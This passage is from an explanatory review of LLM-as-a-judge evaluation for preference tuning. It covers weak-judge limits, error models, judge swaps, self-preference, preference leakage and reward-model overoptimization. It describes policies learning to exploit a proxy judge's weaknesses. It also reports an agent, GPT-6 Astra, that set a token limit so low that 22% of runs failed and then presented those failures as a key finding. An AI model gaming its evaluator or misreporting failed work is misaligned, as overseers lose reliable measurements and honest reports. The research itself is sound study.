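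Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can beat this figure if each verdict is a yes or no, the prompts that people label are a random sample, their labels are correct, and nobody knows the judge's error rates in advance. The paper's main theorem adds the condition that the judge is weak, meaning that it is correct at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. In that case $\rho^2$ is at most one half, so the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed, however many verdicts it supplies.

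To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge's verdict is also right on 90. The model then has ten failures and the judge makes ten mistakes. The judge is most useful when it catches all ten failures and wrongly flags ten good answers, so that half of its flags are false alarms. The squared correlation is then 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels. If the judge instead misses five failures and wrongly flags five good answers, each label is worth only about 1.25.

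The factor of two applies less directly to win rates than to accuracy scores. For a tuned model with a true win rate of 55%, the theorem's condition would require a judge that agrees with the truth on no more than 55% of prompts, which is barely better than tossing a coin. Most judges in preference-tuning papers should clear that bar. The general limit of $1/(1-\rho^2)$ still holds, and in the error model

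$$\rho^2 = \frac{(a-b)^2\,w(1-w)}{W(1-W)}.$$

When the true win rate is 55%, each human label used with the random judge above is worth 1.19 labels used without a judge. With the style-driven judge in an even match, each is worth 1.28. Measuring a win rate near 50% to within 3 points takes about 1,070 human labels without a judge, roughly 900 with the first judge and 840 with the second. If a judge errs equally often in both directions and the match is close, it must agree with the truth on more than about 85% of prompts to cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

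Dorner and colleagues' measurements fit this. When GPT-4 judged MT-Bench answers that experts had also compared, its verdicts made each human label worth nearly two for some models and never more. On MMLU, the value was often well below two, and it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. The value rose somewhat when the judge gave a probability instead of a verdict. With Llama-3.1-405B as the judge, the value then slightly exceeded two for Llama-3-70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5.

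The theorem does not cover cases where judging is much easier than answering, or where a developer has enough data to train a specialised evaluator. It also does not cover choosing which prompts people label instead of sampling at random, although that gained little on MMLU, where the factor stayed below two in all 57 subjects when GPT-4 judged two stronger models. A gain is a difference between two scores, and estimating both jointly on the same prompts can be more efficient than correcting each one separately. The proof covers only unbiased methods, so a researcher who accepts a small bias may need fewer labels.

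### Putting bounds on the judge's error

Shen and colleagues accept such a bias. Their method uses the human-labelled answers to compute a plausible range for each of the judge's two error rates, $a$ and $b$. By default, this is the interval that contains the true rate with 75% probability. The method then finds the combination of true score, $a$ and $b$ that best fits all the labels, keeping $a$ and $b$ within their ranges. The ranges are wide and constrain little when there are few human labels, but they narrow as labels are added.

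According to the theory behind the method, if a researcher knew the judge's error rates $a$ and $b$ exactly, the variance would be that of the human labels alone divided by $1 + (N/n)\rho^2$. That divisor grows without limit as the judge labels more prompts, so the ceiling of $1/(1-\rho^2)$ would no longer apply. Dorner and colleagues' limit therefore exists mostly because researchers have to estimate the error rates.

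Wrong values for $a$ and $b$ bias the estimate, and no amount of data removes that bias. In the earlier example of a style-driven judge and an even match, suppose a researcher assumes $b=0.35$ when it is really 0.40. With far more judge verdicts than human labels, the estimated win rate settles near $(0.625-0.35)/(0.85-0.35)$, or 55%, so the tuned model appears to win a match that is actually tied. Estimating $b$ to within 5 points takes about 370 prompts that the tuned model truly lost, which requires about 740 human labels in an even match. Those 740 labels would measure the win rate directly to within 3.6 points, without a judge.

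In experiments on toxic comments and unsafe answers, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of existing methods that also use a judge. A version that splits the data by the judge's confidence, to allow for a judge that is more reliable on some answers than others, lowered the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. An unbiased method would need about 10% more human labels to reduce its error by 9%, and about 43% more to reduce it by 30%. These gains are useful, but they were measured on yes-or-no failure rates rather than win rates, and the judges were much larger than the models they graded. In the main tests, Llama-3.1-8B judged a half-billion-parameter model, and Llama-3.3-70B judged the seven-billion-parameter Alpaca. The theorems also treat $a$ and $b$ as fixed in advance, but in practice the method estimates their ranges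 from the same labels it then analyses.

### Judging questions the judge cannot answer

The error model treats $a$ and $b$ as constants, but a judge's accuracy probably varies with its knowledge. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested this with 160 finance questions written by professionals and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200, and three people marked each answer as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then served as judges. In the pairwise test, each judge had to pick the correct answer from a pair in which only one was correct. It judged each pair in both orders, and inconsistent choices counted as a tie.

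The table gives the judges' agreement with the human markers as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It separates questions the judge had answered correctly itself from those it had got wrong.

| Judge | No reference, judge had answered correctly | No reference, judge had answered wrongly | Human-written reference, judge had answered correctly | Human-written reference, judge had answered wrongly |
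|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, every judge did much worse on questions it couldn't answer, and Phi-4 did no better than chance. Those questions may just be harder to judge, but a correct reference restored most of the lost agreement for the best judges, which suggests that they could compare responses but didn't know the answer.

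Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) were more sceptical of the link between answering and judging in *Do Before You Judge*. They had 11 models answer questions from 21 tasks and then mark other models' answers to the same questions, one at a time. Judges again scored higher on questions they had answered correctly, but much of that advantage came from a tendency to mark answers as correct. On average, the share of answers they marked correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct, which raises a judge's score when most answers are right. After Lin and colleagues controlled for whether the marked answer was right, the correlation between answering a question correctly and judging it well was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases and never reached 0.5.

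The two results conflict less than they seem to. In Krumdick and colleagues' pairwise test, every pair contains exactly one correct answer, so a judge can't gain by habitually saying "correct", yet judges still do much worse on questions they can't answer themselves. Lin and colleagues' finding is better evidence that knowing the answer isn't enough to judge well. When shown wrong answers to MMLU-Pro questions they had answered correctly, strong judges such as Llama 3.1 405B scored only about 60% on F1, which combines precision and recall.

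Human labels have limits as well. *No Free Labels* excludes 14% of the answers because the markers reached no clear verdict, even though they had reference solutions and each question was designed to have a single right answer. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) cautions that human annotations may not always be a reliable ground truth. Errors in the human labels carry over into any estimate of $a$ and $b$.

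### Agreement across prompts and within a prompt

A judge can agree well with a reference across a whole dataset and still be poor at telling apart two answers to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four answers from Llama models. The judge, GPT-5, scored every answer separately from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 after Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average score. Choosing the answer the judge scored highest achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have achieved.

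The judge and the reference agree mostly on which prompts get low scores whichever model answers them. Differences between prompts account for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference. This agreement doesn't help in a pairwise comparison, where both answers are to the same prompt, so a high overall correlation is weak evidence about $a$ and $b$. The choice of test answers can inflate the correlation further. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the set, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, but the judge was no better at separating the similar answers.

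Five other judges, tested on 500 of the prompts, also had higher correlations with the reference scores overall than within prompts. The two correlations were 0.87 and 0.70 for GPT-5.2, 0.56 and 0.47 for the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini, and 0.47 and 0.27 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Price wasn't a reliable guide to performance, since GPT-4.1-mini captured 44% of the possible improvement, about twice the share that GPT-5 had captured in the larger test. The reference scores came with the dataset, and Landesberg treats them as only a proxy for quality, so the ranking of the judges may partly reflect how closely their preferences match those behind the scores.

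Much of the problem came from scoring answers one at a time. GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores, and two answers to the same prompt tied in 67% of comparisons. On 7,000 pairs, asking it directly which answer was better cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised the captured improvement from 21% to 61%. The sample included 500 easy pairs, which make both figures look better. Among pairs that had tied under separate scoring but that the reference ranked differently, the judge's accuracy ranged from 66% for small quality gaps to 94% for large ones.

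Small gaps are common in preference tuning. If a judge picks the better answer 66% of the time and errs evenly in both directions, it will measure a true win rate of 55% as about 51.6%. Averaging over many prompts can still recover the direction of such a gain, but only if the judge's errors are close to random. Landesberg accepts that overall measures may be suitable for comparing whole models.

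### The case for weak judges

People can often tell which of two essays is better without being able to write either, and checking a solved puzzle takes less skill than solving it. A judge comparing two answers only has to decide which is better, so it doesn't need a complete standard of quality. A smaller model may also recognise good tone, format and helpfulness well enough to compare answers. If judging is that much easier than answering, a model can be weaker than the policy overall and still judge it competently. By the definition used here, such a model would not be a weak judge, and the factor-of-two limit would not apply.

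The evidence supports part of this argument. On questions it couldn't answer, GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.30 when it compared two answers and 0.16 when it graded one alone. Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.39 and 0.13. Krumdick and colleagues caution that the pairwise task was easier by design, because each pair contained one right and one wrong answer. Even so, the judges compared answers far less reliably when they couldn't answer the question themselves than when they could. The tests also measured only judgments of correctness, not how well a weak judge compares two correct answers that differ in helpfulness or tone, where a bias toward the tuned style would do the most damage.

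The evidence for giving a judge a reference answer is stronger. With a human-written reference, a small judge such as Qwen 2.5 7B could outperform the much larger GPT-4o working without one. But the reference had to be correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, agreement averaged over the judges was 0.46 without a reference, 0.69 with a human-written one and 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that people had verified. A subtly wrong reference lowered it to 0.21. Wrong references are a practical concern, because Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers supplied with MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions were wrong or had invalid reasoning.

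A judge can also write its own reference, but any mistakes in that reference carry over to its judgments. Self-written references raised GPT-4o's pairwise kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it could answer and lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on the rest. Lin and colleagues saw a similar pattern on MMLU-Pro, where such references improved judging only for models that answered more than half the questions correctly. When the policy is stronger than the judge, this method does harm on the questions of most interest.

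Debate is meant to supply the missing knowledge through argument. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a strong model proposes a solution and defends it, and the same model, acting as a critic, agrees or disagrees. A weaker model then decides whether the solution is correct. The comparison condition, consultancy, has the proposer's defence but no critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, all with answers a program can check. The gains below are in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

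| Strong model and judge | Task | Tasks solved alone, strong model and judge | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
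| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

Where debate helped, judges accepted bad solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected good ones about as often as before. In the error model, debate lowered $b$ and left $a$ roughly unchanged, which is the correction needed when a judge is biased towards the tuned model. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

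Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Both conditions failed in the two pairs that showed no gain. With only five pairs, this is a hypothesis that fits the data. It does match the earlier results they describe, in which debate helped mainly when the debaters could see a passage hidden from the judge, and had weak or no effect when the judge could see everything.

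The method is most useful when a stronger model exists but a developer doesn't trust it to grade its own work. It relies on claims that the judge can check, such as an input that makes a program fail. The judge can't check a critic's objection to an answer's tone or helpfulness in this way, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether the benefit extends to such tasks.

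## Experiments that change the judge and keep the answers

In a judge swap, a researcher keeps every answer from an evaluation and has a different model score them. The policy, the prompts and the opponent stay the same, so any change in the win rate comes from the judge. In terms of the error model, the true win rate $w$ stays fixed and only the judge's error rates change. If the two judges give win rates $W_1$ and $W_2$, then

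$$W_1 - W_2 = (a_1-a_2)\,w + (b_1-b_2)(1-w).$$

If two judges' results on the same answers differ by more than sampling error, at least one judge is misjudging the models, but the difference doesn't show which. Two judges with the same faults would agree, just as two perfect judges would. Adding judges doesn't solve this, because each one adds one observation and two unknowns.

Swapping the judge can still detect one kind of error, a bias towards one of the two models. If one judge puts the tuned model clearly ahead and another puts it clearly behind, at least one of them is biased, because random errors alone can't turn a lead into a deficit.

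### An early comparison from 2023

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had several language models and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare six chatbots' answers to the MT-Bench questions. The chatbots' average win rates were similar whoever judged. But the chatbots differed widely in quality, from LLaMA-13B, which scored 2.6 out of 10 on the benchmark, to GPT-4, which scored 9.0. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with people nearly 100% of the time on the most lopsided pairs of chatbots, but only about 70% of the time on the closest ones. Many preference-tuning papers compare close pairs, so this result is weak evidence that a small gain would remain with a different judge.

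### Larger and newer judges

Researchers often change judges because a larger or newer model has come out. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested both kinds of upgrade in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. They ran four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 (1.7 to 32 billion parameters) and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 on the same labelled examples, with GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro as reference points.

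| Dataset | Examples | Qwen3-1.7B accuracy | Qwen3-32B accuracy | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (pairs designed to mislead a judge) | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM (general pairs) | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena (pairs with user votes) | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict (single technical answers, three grades) | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

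On the three pairwise datasets, Yang and colleagues compared each judge with the next one in its series, counting the examples that only one of the two got right. They ran 18 of these tests and corrected for that number. Only the step from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B gave a reliable gain, and only on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. On LLMBar, it raised accuracy from 46.3%, no better than guessing, to 61.7%. The next two steps, to 14 and then 32 billion parameters, added about six points in total.

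No MiniMax release differed from the one before it by more than 2.2 points, and none of those differences was significant even before the correction. This doesn't show that the releases are equally good, because if two judges disagree on 10% of LLMBar's 419 pairs, an uncorrected test can detect a difference in their accuracies only if it is about 3 points or more.

Differences in accuracy between judges have only a modest effect on a win rate. If the Chatbot Arena labels are right and the judges err at random, a true win rate of 60% would come out as 52.5% with Qwen3-1.7B, 53.8% with Qwen3-32B and 54.8% with mimo-v2-pro. Judges that differ by 10 or 20 points on the same answers therefore probably have different biases, not just different accuracies.

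Conversely, equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal win rates. Two judges that are each right on 85% of pairs could disagree on as many as 30% of them if they make different mistakes. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy on labelled pairs and did not score a tuned model against its rival, so their results don't show how much a MiniMax upgrade would change a published gain.

Stronger judges were less biased on LLMBar, but still biased. Reversing the order of the answers changed 32.0% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts. For the four MiniMax judges, the rate ranged from 11.7% to 14.7%, and the newest release, M2.7, had the highest. Yang and colleagues measured verbosity bias by padding answers with a fixed, uninformative string. This bias fell from 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B to about 0.13 for MiniMax. Across the eight judges, the correlation between accuracy and the rate of changed verdicts was −0.957, but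 this figure comes from one dataset and two model families, so it may not hold for other judges.

Swapping the judge also changes how many replies the evaluation software can read. In their main tests, Yang and colleagues therefore used only the examples on which both judges gave a readable verdict. Their debate experiment had no such filter. When Qwen3-1.7B debated a stronger model, the final decisions were about 30 points more accurate than those in the first round. Some of this improvement may come from the software counting every unreadable first-round reply as a vote for answer A, and it kept no record of how often it did so.

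### Judges related to the source of the training data

A judge may favour a model because the model learned from that judge or a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage* with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each wrote answers to the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned a separate copy of a small pretrained model on each set of answers, so the three "students" differed only in their teacher. The students answered the AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard prompts, and the teachers judged the students against each other.

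In the match between GPT-4o's student and Gemini's student, both trained from Mistral-7B, the winner on AlpacaEval 2 depended on the judge.

| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| Average of the two | 45.95% | 54.05% |

The answers are identical in both rows, so changing the judge alone moved the result by 18.3 points. With 805 prompts, each win rate has a sampling error of about ±3.5 points, so random errors can't explain the reversal and at least one judge was biased.

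Li and colleagues summarise such a table as a preference leakage score. Let $W_j(i)$ be the win rate that teacher $j$, acting as judge, gives to teacher $i$'s student, and let $A_i$ be that student's average over the two judges. The score is the average relative amount by which each judge overrates its own student:

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_i(i)-A_i}{A_i} + \frac{W_j(j)-A_j}{A_j}\right).$$

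Each judge rated its own student 9.15 points above the average, so the score is $\frac{1}{2}(9.15/45.95 + 9.15/54.05)$, or 18.4%. The score is almost the same as the gap in percentage points between the two judges when the students are closely matched, but larger than the gap when one student is much stronger.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students, Arena-Hard / AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen-2.5-14B students, Arena-Hard / AlpacaEval 2 |
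|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% / 18.4% | 37.1% / 18.6% |
| Llama and Gemini | 13.1% / 19.8% | 25.4% / 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% / 1.4% | 1.0% / 2.3% |

Every large leakage score involves Gemini, although Li and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread. If each judge adds a fixed bonus for its own student, the AlpacaEval 2 scores for the Mistral students imply a bonus of about 18 points from Gemini, 1 from Llama and none from GPT-4o. Human comparisons of 100 AlpacaEval questions also ranked Gemini as the most biased judge, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama. This would make GPT-4o's 55.1% closer to the truth than Gemini's 36.8%. But GPT-4o and Llama may instead share a bias that favours both of their students equally. The leakage score would not reveal this, because it measures only the difference between two judges.

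The size of the effect depends on how closely the judge is related to the source of the data. Li and colleagues varied this relationship using GPT and Gemini models, with Mistral models as the students.

| Source of the training data | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
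| A model trained on the judge's answers, different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge (GPT-4o data, GPT-4 Turbo as judge) | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| A distant relative (GPT-4o data, GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge) | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

The judge's preferences remained almost as strong after passing through an intermediate model, so a developer can inherit them from a dataset without using the judge. The low score for distantly related models is harder to interpret because GPT-3.5 Turbo and its Gemini counterpart are also weaker judges, and random errors shrink the gap between judges regardless of their preferences.

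Li and colleagues found much less leakage with preference tuning than in these students, which learned by imitation. They fine-tuned a model on human-written answers, then had GPT-4o or Gemini choose between pairs of sampled answers and trained the model on the choices with DPO. The leakage score was 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2, and the second figure is within sampling error. A likely reason for the lower leakage is that comparisons teach the model which of two answers to prefer without giving it the judge's own text to copy.

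Leakage of this kind inflates a gain over the starting checkpoint, because the judge's preferences shaped the tuned model but not the checkpoint. A related judge could add between zero and nearly 8 points, depending on how the Arena-Hard gap divides between the two judges. The median win-rate gain in Anand's audit was 7.0 points. The bias largely cancels when two methods train on the same preferences and only their scores are compared. However, if a developer's supervised fine-tuning data came from the judge, the starting checkpoint may already benefit from leakage.

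Leakage was lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and higher on writing and programming, where many answers are acceptable. Li and colleagues also sorted the judges' stated reasons and found less leakage in judgments about completeness than in judgments about fairness. Preference tuning mostly changes tone, format and helpfulness, so its evaluations are likely to contain many of the judgments more prone to leakage.

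Recognition does not seem to explain why the judges favoured their own students. When asked whether an answer came from its own student, each judge did about as well as guessing or worse. A small trained classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the students did differ in consistent ways. Li and colleagues had another model, Qwen-3-8B, rewrite the answers to remove distinctive features. For the GPT and Gemini pair, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% after it removed style, 9.8% after it removed format and 11.2% after it removed wording. Rewriting every answer with one model probably makes the answers more alike in other ways too, so these reductions can't be attributed entirely to the feature removed.

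### Self-preference

A judge may also favour its own answers. In the 2023 comparison, Claude-v1 gave its own answers a win rate about 25% higher than people did, and GPT-4 gave its own a win rate about 10% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers. Zheng and colleagues considered this inconclusive, partly because the judges also favoured some other models. A controlled test would require rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, which is hard to do.

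Later researchers tried to separate self-preference from a justified preference for better answers. Human labels help by showing how often people prefer the same model's answers. But a judge may differ from people for reasons unrelated to authorship, such as favouring detailed answers. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, therefore also uses six control judges. It measures how much more a judge favours a related model than people do, then subtracts the corresponding figure for the controls. The result was positive for most judges and criteria, which is evidence of self-preference beyond what quality and common judging habits explain.

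For example, suppose that people prefer a model's answers 50% of the time, the related judge 60% and the control judges 56%. The related judge's excess is 10 points and the controls' is 6, so the measured self-preference is 4 points. If all the judges score the same comparisons, the human figure cancels out and the result is 60 minus 56. The calculation removes the 6 points that every judge adds, which are still an error by the human standard but don't count as self-preference.

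Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that advanced capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse. But position and verbosity bias were lower in the more accurate judges on LLMBar. A developer who switches to a stronger judge may therefore reduce position and verbosity bias but keep or increase self-preference.

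A stricter test could use practical tasks with a known human standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group, tested six models on tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of employees. If a model preferred its own output on such a task to human work that people had graded higher, quality couldn't explain the preference.

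Such a preference could still arise because the judge fails to notice faults, not because it favours familiar text. In a pilot experiment from an earlier round of the same project, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A judge that misses such a fault would overrate any work containing it, whoever produced the work. Having unrelated models judge the same pairs, as *PRIMEAPE*'s control judges do, would help to separate the two explanations.

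In preference tuning, the judge and the policy are rarely the same model. Self-preference matters more when they are, or when the judge wrote the opponent's answers, as on AlpacaEval 2.

### The same tuned models under three judges

The summarisation experiment by Ahmed and colleagues directly tests how a preference-tuning result changes with the judge. They trained two versions of Qwen 1.5B that allowed for different amounts of error in the training judge's preferences. They then compared each version on 1,000 prompts with a policy tuned by the same rival method. They used none of the three evaluation judges in training. The table gives the win rates over the rival.

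| Version of the policy | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Gemma-4-31B | Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small allowance for error (0.01) | 70.8% | 57.7% | 49.2% |
| Larger allowance for error (0.05) | 62.5% | 61.5% | 73.2% |

The size of the gain changed more than its sign. The first version's lead over the rival ranged from slightly below zero to 20.8 points, and the second version's from 11.5 to 23.2 points. Five of the six results favour the new method, and the sixth, 49.2%, is a statistical tie. Ahmed and colleagues can therefore reasonably conclude that their method often beats the rival, but not by how much.

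The ranking of the two versions also changed with the judge. The first version scored 8.3 points higher under DeepSeek's model, while the second scored 24.0 points higher under Nemotron and 3.8 points higher under Gemma, though the Gemma difference is within sampling error. A researcher using only one judge could have chosen either setting and had an apparently solid result to support it.

Random errors at the same rate for both versions can't explain this pattern, because they would shrink both leads in the same proportion and leave the ratio between them the same for every judge. The ratio of the first version's lead to the second's was 1.7 for DeepSeek's model, 0.7 for Gemma and about zero for Nemotron. Nemotron can distinguish between summaries, since it gave the largest win rate in the table. The judges probably have different preferences about summaries, or find different errors in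 them.

Averaging across the judges would hide their disagreement. The first version averages 59.2% and the second 65.7%, so the second seems clearly better. Without Nemotron, the first version leads, 64.3% to 62.0%. Najafi and Fyshe's win rates average GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so they could have the same problem if those two judges disagree.

The DPO experiment in *Preference Leakage* showed a smaller effect. Its Arena-Hard leakage score of 7.7% means that changing the judge moved the result by at most about 8 points, even though each judge had been used to train one of the competitors. Two experiments are too few to establish a typical figure for preference tuning, but in both, changing the judge moved the result by as much as many published gains.

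### Judges with the same bias

If several judges agree that a tuned model is better, the gain is less likely to come from a bias peculiar to one judge. But their agreement is much weaker evidence that the model really is better, because judges tend to make the same mistakes.

The 2023 data already contained signs of this. On Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 agreed with each other 94% of the time when both gave a definite verdict. GPT-4 agreed with the human votes 87% of the time, and GPT-3.5 agreed with them 83% of the time. If the human votes were always right and the two judges erred independently, the judges would agree on only about 74% of pairs. Some of the excess comes from noise in individual votes, since both judges can be right when they contradict a voter.

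A small experiment by Zheng and colleagues avoids that difficulty. They took 23 answers containing numbered lists and added to each a rephrased copy of its own list, which made the answer longer without adding information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in only two. A researcher who swapped Claude-v1 for GPT-3.5 would have found almost no change and might have concluded that the padding improved the answers. A majority vote of all three judges would also have wrongly favored the padded version in at least 19 cases.

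Yang and colleagues measured how far shared errors reduce the value of extra votes. If $K$ votes have errors with correlation $\rho$, their average is only as precise as

$$\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. When Yang and colleagues sampled the same judge repeatedly on LLMBar, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 and about 0.7 for MiniMax. Five votes are then worth about 1.0 independent vote from Qwen3 and 1.3 from MiniMax. Juries made up of different models also did worse than they would have done with independent errors, so mixing model families did not fully solve the problem.

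Swapping judges is most informative when the two have different known biases. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Llama and two other judges preferred answers padded with filler, with bias scores of 0.24 to 0.44, while Claude leaned the other way at −0.12 and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. If tuning made a model's answers longer, replacing Llama with Claude could reveal that part of the gain came from length. Sometimes no available judge offers that contrast. In some of *PRIMEAPE*'s breakdowns by criterion and language, all twelve judges favoured the longer answer more than people did, so swapping one for another could have changed the size of the error but not removed it.

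## Training against one judge and scoring with another

A judge swap tests judges on answers that already exist. Preference tuning pushes the policy toward new answers that the training judge scores highly, so a judge that was accurate on the old answers can fail on the new ones. This means $a$ and $b$ in the error model are no longer constants. If the policy learns to produce answers with a fault that the judge misses, $b$ (the chance that the judge prefers the tuned answer when it is worse) rises during training.

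A policy can learn to exploit weaknesses in the judge it was trained against, so researchers often score the finished policy with a different, stronger judge. This works only if the evaluation judge doesn't share those weaknesses.

### Proxy and gold judges

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) devised the standard experiment on this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. This gold judge labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against these proxies and scored the results with the gold judge.

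They raised the proxy's score in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the policy itself changes. Both move the answers some distance $d$ from those of the starting checkpoint, where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. With the starting checkpoint's gold score set to zero, the gold score followed

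$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. In both cases the gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising. For best-of-$n$, the peak comes at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the policy is no better than its starting checkpoint. A researcher who sees only the proxy's score gets no warning at either point.

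Random noise in the proxy explains part of the gap. If the proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the real share of any rise in the score is

$$\frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(noise)}}.$$

If the gold score and the noise have equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. Noise of this kind exaggerates a gain but never reverses it, so the fall in the gold score must have another cause. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

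Larger proxies and more labels gave higher gold scores. A six-billion-parameter policy gained less from tuning than the smaller one, but the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. A penalty on KL divergence, the usual restraint in RLHF, only had the same effect as stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

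Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with newer models in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their gold judge had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They derived a limit on the true gain from $M$ comparisons:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among answers, $K$ is the KL divergence that training allows, and $p$ is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, more optimisation against the same proxy no longer raises the limit, and more data raises it very slowly. In the experiments, the peak gold gain grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$ between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

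Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy instead of training one, so the policy could not develop new kinds of answers. Gao and colleagues did train policies, but considered them too weak to actively manipulate the proxy. They cautioned that their formulas might no longer hold once models could do so.

### Similar judges, very different policies

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment with more capable models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It scored answers from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of these scores to fine-tune Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as the judges used in training.

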